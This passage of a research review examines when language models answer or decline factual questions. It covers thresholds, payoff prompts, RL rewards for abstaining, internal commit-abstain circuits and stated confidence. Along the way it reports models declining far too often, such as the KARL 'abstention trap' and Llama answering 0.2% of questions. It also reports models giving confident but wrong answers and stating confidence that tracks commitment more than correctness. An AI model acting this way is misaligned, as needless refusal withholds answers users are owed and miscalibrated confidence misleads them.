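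At the same commit rate, the answers with the highest truth scores were only 2 to 4 points more accurate than those the models gave with the line, a difference that could be chance. The external threshold therefore gave much better control over how many questions the system answered, but there was no clear evidence that it better separated correct answers from wrong ones. It also depends on suitable calibration data. With probabilities calibrated on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had answered none.

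These results may not carry over to the largest models. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, although not enough. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the final versions of the small models also scored lower at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by abstaining on every question, but none of them abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%.

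### Announced payoffs and forced guesses

A prompt could also improve discrimination by making a model consider its confidence before it decides whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that combines a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, a scoring rule, and five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, or when p is above 70%.

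When the model declines, it must still give its best guess and a confidence for it, so the researchers can count the right answers it withheld. They also ran a simpler prompt that asked for confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles. They ranked those answers by stated confidence and kept the highest-ranked ones, as many as I-CALM had given. The table compares the two methods on PopQA at the same commit rate.

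| Model | C | A with I-CALM | A with the confidence ranking | Right answers withheld by I-CALM | Right answers withheld by the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 64.5% | 67.7% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 48.5% | 42.9% | 19.5% | 36.1% |

I-CALM clearly improved selection for Llama, which gave more right answers without answering more questions. Llama didn't know more with I-CALM. The figures imply that about 27% of its answers and guesses together were right, compared with 30% with the simpler prompt. For Gemini, the difference in A was within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than if the researchers had just ranked its answers by confidence. The results on SimpleQA Verified were similar, with a gain for Llama, almost no difference for Gemini and a loss for GPT-5 mini.

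Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved "abstention quality" by 28.7% over the best alternative at the same commit rate. That figure averages a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

Zong and colleagues measure abstention quality by adding the share of errors the model withheld to the share of right answers it gave, then subtracting 1. This measure works well at a fixed commit rate, but it changes when only the threshold moves. The first model in the earlier worked example scores 0 if it answers everything, 0.64 with a threshold of 50% and 0.62 with a threshold of 90%, although its discrimination stays the same. So when Zong and colleagues find that adding payoffs and then principles raises the measure, the improvement may come from a better threshold. For GPT-5 mini, all the prompts they tried fell close to a single curve of errors against abstentions,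 as we would expect if the prompts mainly moved the threshold.

The payoffs also influenced when GPT-5 mini answered, but the model did not follow them strictly. With the penalty for a wrong answer raised from 1 point to 100, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 99.4%. Yet the model's error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, declining always scored higher, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it was able to produce. It responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors.

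Just allowing a model to decline can have an even larger and less predictable effect. When a prompt told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, Gemini answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

### How a reward for declining sets a threshold

Training can build a preference for declining into the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the same calculation as for exam penalties, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50% for homework help and 99% for medical diagnosis.

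In a common method called group relative policy optimization, a model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two decline to answer. With λ at 1, the average reward is (2 − 4) / 8, or −0.25. Declining earns 0, which is above average, so declining that question becomes more likely. If four replies were right and two wrong, the average would be 0.25 and declining would become less likely. In general, training makes declining more likely when the share of attempted answers that are right is below λ / (1 + λ).

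A right-or-wrong reward has no such threshold. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, declining scores the same as a wrong answer, and training makes declining less likely whenever one of the other replies to the question is right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different Wei from the lead author of SimpleQA) found that this reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero.

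The method can also make a model refuse too often. When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals always earn the higher reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstention early in training, which can lead it into an "abstention trap" before it has discovered answers it could get right. Once all its replies to a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, so training has no difference in reward to learn from.

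The size of the reward matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Does training lose right answers?

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B without access to documents, averaged over four sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. R-Tuning does the same, but replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of the model's 256 attempts at the question was correct.

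| Training | Right | Wrong | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 37.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 24.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 36.7% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 37.3% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 60.2% |

The models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL committed to an answer on almost the same share of questions, but the TruthRL model's answers were right far more often. The R-Tuning model's answers were right about as often as the untrained model's, which is what would happen if it had learned to decline at random. But ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the number of right answers, so R-Tuning may have taught the model to decline fairly well while damaging its knowledge. Forcing the R-Tuning model to answer every question would show which explanation is correct.

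TruthRL appears to have cut wrong answers by 32.6 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. It probably suppressed more right answers than that, because the training may also have improved the model's underlying answers. When trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the same model got 36.7% right. If TruthRL improved the underlying answers by the same amount, the model then withheld right answers to about 6% of questions and wrong answers to about 43%. That would still be good selection, since only about one in eight of the withheld answers would have been right. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong ones from 61.4% to 12.9%.

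Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested more directly whether a model keeps its knowledge. They trained two Qwen3 models on real requests from chatbot users. A reply scored 1 if it didn't contradict the web pages retrieved for that request, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so under this reward alone, answering could never score higher than declining. The models kept answering because the training objective also penalised them for moving too far from their original behavior.

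When the prompt allowed Qwen3-8B to decline, its share of wrong answers on PopQA and a set of difficult science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training. The model had learned to withhold answers without losing the ability to produce them. Chen and colleagues report that it mostly kept its right answers when it was free to decline. They stopped training if performance on any of their general tests fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the model kept its abilities.

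### Train the model, or filter its answers?

A developer who wants a model to decline more often can train a separate selector to decide which answers to release, without changing the model itself. Terven and colleagues compared the selector described earlier with four variants of reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B for both. The variants differed in how many replies they compared at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward used the threshold in the prompt. The table shows averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. The score column uses their scoring rule, which gives 0 for not answering.

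| Method | C | A | Right, of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 57.1% | 45.3% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring variant | 27.6% | 77.9% | 21.5% | 0.009 |
| Reinforcement learning, variant closest to the selector in C | 31.0% | 74.3% | 23.0% | −0.001 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | 26.4% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious and its answers more accurate, but the model also lost about half of its right answers. At almost the same commit rate, the selector's answers were 11 points more accurate than the trained model's. However, the selector had more training data, since it learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run used 504. The selector still took much less time to train, at 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement learning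 runs.

The trained models also barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. Terven and colleagues measured the commit rate on a smaller set of 200 trivia questions at six thresholds, four of which appear here.

| Method | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring variant | 29.8% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
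| Learned selector | 45.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

The way the method compares replies may be part of the reason. If every reply in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and the model gets no signal to be more careful. Only groups that contain both answers and refusals can teach the model what the threshold means. The variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold responded to it about as much as the variant whose reward used it.

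Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach a model to choose well when to answer. The results varied a lot between runs, and TruthRL did much better with different models, data and grading. On NQ-Open, the second set of questions, every variant scored worse on average than answering nothing, and so did the selector.

Training a model directly on decisions at different thresholds has had mixed results too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%, using calibrated estimates of its chance of being right. Its accuracy when told to guess didn't fall, so there was no sign of lost knowledge. But it answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, than at the stricter threshold of 50% (17% versus 31%). Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered steadily fewer questions as the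 threshold rose.

Even then, the behavior was fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the version trained on two thresholds answered only 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 93%. With the same instruction, the version trained on four thresholds also went back to answering 93%. An application that asks for short replies could therefore accidentally undo the effect of the training.

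The task may be easier for a developer who needs only one threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites results from *Honesty over Accuracy* in which a model trained to use the penalty stated in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied outside the model.

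## Why do models answer when they carry signs that they should not?

Models that lack a fact often answer anyway instead of saying they don't know, even after training or instructions that encourage them to decline. The missing fact and the decision to answer have different causes.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

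The bound uses facts that appear only once to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further notices will probably concern people the text never mentioned. The model has no way to know those birthdays. The bound doesn't assume that models forget what they have read only once.

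OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper gives the exact statement. If s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces replies it rates as fairly likely and how often such replies occur in real text. With a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so if s is 20%, the error rate must be at least about 19% minus δ.

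Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. The bound holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

A finished chatbot doesn't have to be calibrated in this sense. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very badly. OpenAI therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline, although most benchmarks reward guessing. The bound explains why models have gaps, but not how a chatbot that can decline ends up answering.

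### An early push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer or abstain. Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. They identified 17 abstaining tokens, which typically open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unknown". They define the commit-abstain margin as the highest score among answering tokens minus the highest score among abstaining tokens. If "Paris" scores 20 and "Unfortunately" scores 18, the margin is 2 and the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

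The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of three test sets, half of them unanswerable. In one set, the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as future events. In another, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In the third, one of several documents that the model needs is missing.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averaged 0.81 and was above 0.5 for every combination of model and test set. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

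Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge, since the models carried information about which questions were unanswerable. But that information was imperfect. An AUROC of 0.81 summarises a whole set of questions, so it doesn't show that the model had a clear signal about each one it wrongly answered. The published figures also imply that the margin favoured declining on about 29% of the answerable questions. Raising the threshold for answering would therefore have led the models to answer fewer unanswerable questions but decline more answerable ones.

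To find which parts of the model influence the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component they tested. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close all of them. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resisted this pressure, about 5% of the components in a typical model.

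The components of a model that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Even on questions the model correctly declined, the margin in favour of answering grew until about 80% of the way through the layers, after which the later layers pushed strongly toward declining. On questions the model wrongly answered, the push toward answering continued until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that followed was too weak to reverse it.

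Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to three cut wrong decisions to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrong decisions to decline from 32.0% to 41.5%, as we would expect from a change in threshold. More surprisingly, removing the answering components made the models answer more often and lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. Those components evidently carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing the model to answer.

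Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right on 81.4% of the questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The model therefore seems to lose some useful information when it adds the components' contributions together.

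Part of the gain may come from a better threshold, because the researchers tuned the classifier's threshold and left the margin's at zero. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose, from 0.78 to 0.86. The average gain in accuracy was smaller, 6.9 points, on two test sets the classifier hadn't trained on.

The study explains wrong answers only to questions that a model should decline. It doesn't explain why a model gets an ordinary question wrong, for example by naming Virgil van Dijk when the correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

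### Wrong answers when the right one was available

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied models' answers to ordinary factual questions. They added up the probabilities, at the start of a model's answer, of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if this total was at least 20%. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow users' requests.

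In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12% and "C", the start of another accepted name, 13%. Together, these three tokens had about 50%. But the model picks the single most probable token, which was "Mos" at 31%, so it began a wrong answer.

This problem differs from answering a question with no known answer, where declining loses nothing because the model has no useful information. In the Saint Basil's example, declining would avoid the error but also lose an answer the model could have given by combining the probabilities of the different names. A system that used only the top token's 31% probability might wrongly classify the model as having no useful information.

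In about 80% of commitment failures, unlike in this example, the model's first token fit the right answer but the rest of its answer did not. A model might answer "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that Adam Smith was among the model's candidate answers. In the clearer cases, the right answer had at least 20% of the probability but the model started with a token that didn't fit it. The table shows both counts for the Llama models, each of which answered 3,000 questions.

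| Model size | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3%) |
| 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 (8%) |
| 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (9%) |
| 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |

Larger models made fewer errors but more commitment failures. (The grading looked for a listed answer in the reply, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right but worded differently.)

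Adding up the probabilities of different names for the same answer would help small models more than large ones. In the largest models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was already on one token, but a wrong token was more probable. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama's clearer failures, the wrong token was on average about 1.45 times as probable as all the tokens for the right answer combined. To recover the right answer, the model would need a search or another check, or it could give a hedged reply naming both candidates.

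Instruction tuning seems to make the wrong choices more decisive. In the clearer failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 33% in the smallest instruction-tuned Llama to 49% in the largest, but only from 26% to 33% in the base versions. The contrast was even larger in the Qwen models, although the largest Qwen came from an older generation than the others.

### Stated confidence and the choice to answer

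Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether models report low confidence in such errors, using eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention that it could later decline. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

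Stated confidence predicted this later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. It still carried some information about correctness, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.77 across the tests, but the lowest of these is barely better than chance (0.5).

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Suppose confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model declines whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Confidence will then predict almost perfectly whether the model answers, because it determines that choice, but it will predict correctness only as well as the noise allows.

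Kumaran tested this explanation with a second measure of confidence, the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. In models that answer without reasoning first, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and it predicted correctness and the choice to answer about equally well. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice to answer (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to contain some information about the model's readiness to commit to an answer that isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

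Gemma 4 31B, an open model, showed a similar pattern internally. A simple classifier could use the model's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of declining, to predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later decline. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the same activity reached only 0.66. Kumaran could also make the model decline more often by shifting its activity in a direction associated with low stated confidence.

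A "95% confident" label beside an answer is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it appears to a user, because the model's stated confidence and its decision to answer partly reflect the same internal state.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that another open model, Gemma 3 27B, was much less likely to decline when it was more confident in its choice. But its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so declining improved its accuracy only slightly. On multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, the model got 55.1% right and 44.9% wrong. With the option, it got 41.6% right and 31.2% wrong, and declined 27.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55% to 57%. If its other answers stayed the same, about half of the answers it withheld would have been right.

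Other models have useful information about their limits but don't act on it. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tested 16 models in subjects where they were weak. Even models that judged their abilities better than chance failed to act on that knowledge in 56.2% of cases. Showing the models their own profiles wasn't enough to fix this. An outside system that used the profiles to decide which questions to hand over cut the failures by 76%.

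### Impressive data about unpredictable questions

Material in the prompt can also make a model more willing to answer, even when it gives the model no useful information. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Any probability counted as committing.

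| What the model saw | Commit rate |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

With the full panel, the models had an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always predicting 50%.

In a separate test with 24 events, Aggarwal compared real indicators with invented ones. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a longer one. They committed 38.3% of the time when Aggarwal replaced the longer panel's technical indicators with values from another date, and 36.8% when every number on it was false. The false numbers were consistent with one another, so the models couldn't have spotted the change. But the longer panel made them more willing to answer whether or not its numbers were true, so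 its effect must have come from how it looked.

Most of the models' probabilities were close to 50%, so the 54.0% commit rate with the full panel is not a rate of confident hallucination. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% reduces it to 7.5%. Many of the other replies would pass as sensible hedges, since "about 55%" means that the outcome is nearly a coin flip.

The average also hides large differences between models. In the test with invented data, four models never committed and three nearly always did. Three Claude models accounted for most of the change. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the longer real panel and 70.8% with invented indicators.

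Telling the models to decide first whether a question was knowable removed most of the effect. In Aggarwal's test, they then classed 90% of the questions with a full panel as unpredictable, and the commit rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. The first instruction did not measurably worsen their performance on questions they could answer from the panel, so it seems to have improved their choice of which questions to decline instead of making them more cautious about everything. The models could evidently recognise an unpredictable question when asked to, but they may not have recognised it when they answered without the instruction.

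The probabilities in these replies barely changed as the panel grew. This need not conflict with Kumaran's finding, because the probabilities were forecasts of whether the price would rise, and a model can be confident that the right forecast is 50%. In another test, on cryptocurrency prices, Aggarwal also asked the models to rate how much of an edge they had in predicting the outcome. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, the average rating rose from 2.0 to 14.1 and the commit rate rose from 0% to 50%. That fits Kumaran's account, in which stated confidence and willingness to answer rise together.

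### Do larger models work the same way?

Large models show the same behaviour, but most of the evidence about its internal causes comes from small ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested two model sizes from each of five families. The table shows averages over the three test sets, and a positive margin counts as a decision to answer.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
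|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4, 9) | 0.76, 0.82 | 34%, 11% | 27%, 45% |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12) | 0.75, 0.88 | 41%, 26% | 25%, 16% |
| Llama 3 (3, 8) | 0.72, 0.81 | 32%, 21% | 39%, 45% |
| Ministral 3 (3, 14) | 0.82, 0.88 | 24%, 36% | 29%, 9% |
| Phi-4 (4, 14) | 0.81, 0.86 | 32%, 16% | 21%, 37% |

The larger model separated the two kinds of question better in every family, but both kinds of mistake became less common only in Gemma. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models were less willing to answer than the smaller ones, while the larger Ministral model was more willing. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions about everyday situations. Even if still larger models tell the two kinds of question apart more reliably, we can't tell from their size alone how often they will answer when they shouldn't.

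Nguyen and colleagues also trained their classifier on two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. It improved decisions by 6.3 points on average, but the gain ranged from 1 point for Gemma to about 15 points for Qwen, both on the same test set. A similar circuit therefore seems useful in larger models, though to widely varying degrees.

In Yeom and colleagues' study, the problem was more common in larger models, the largest of which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. Still, both studies measure the decision at the first token, which suits models that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write a long analysis first and change course several times, so its first token may be a poor predictor of whether it will answer. Token probabilities are also less useful in reasoning models. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make in these models, stated confidence predicted correctness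 better than token probability did.

Kumaran's behavioural result also holds for large reasoning models, where the gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness is about the same. The internal evidence comes only from two Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, whose internal activity Kumaran could access.

Aggarwal's tests on cryptocurrency prices, sports results and the weather suggest that general ability doesn't determine whether leading models answer, either. With the full panel, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version both committed to an answer on every unpredictable question, while Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 86.1% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on none. In the test with invented data, however, Haiku committed more often than Opus when given the longer panel of real indicators, on 45.8% of questions compared with 12.5%. A model's willingness to answer can therefore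 depend heavily on the kind of question.

Large models can also learn to hold back, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on AA-Omniscience.
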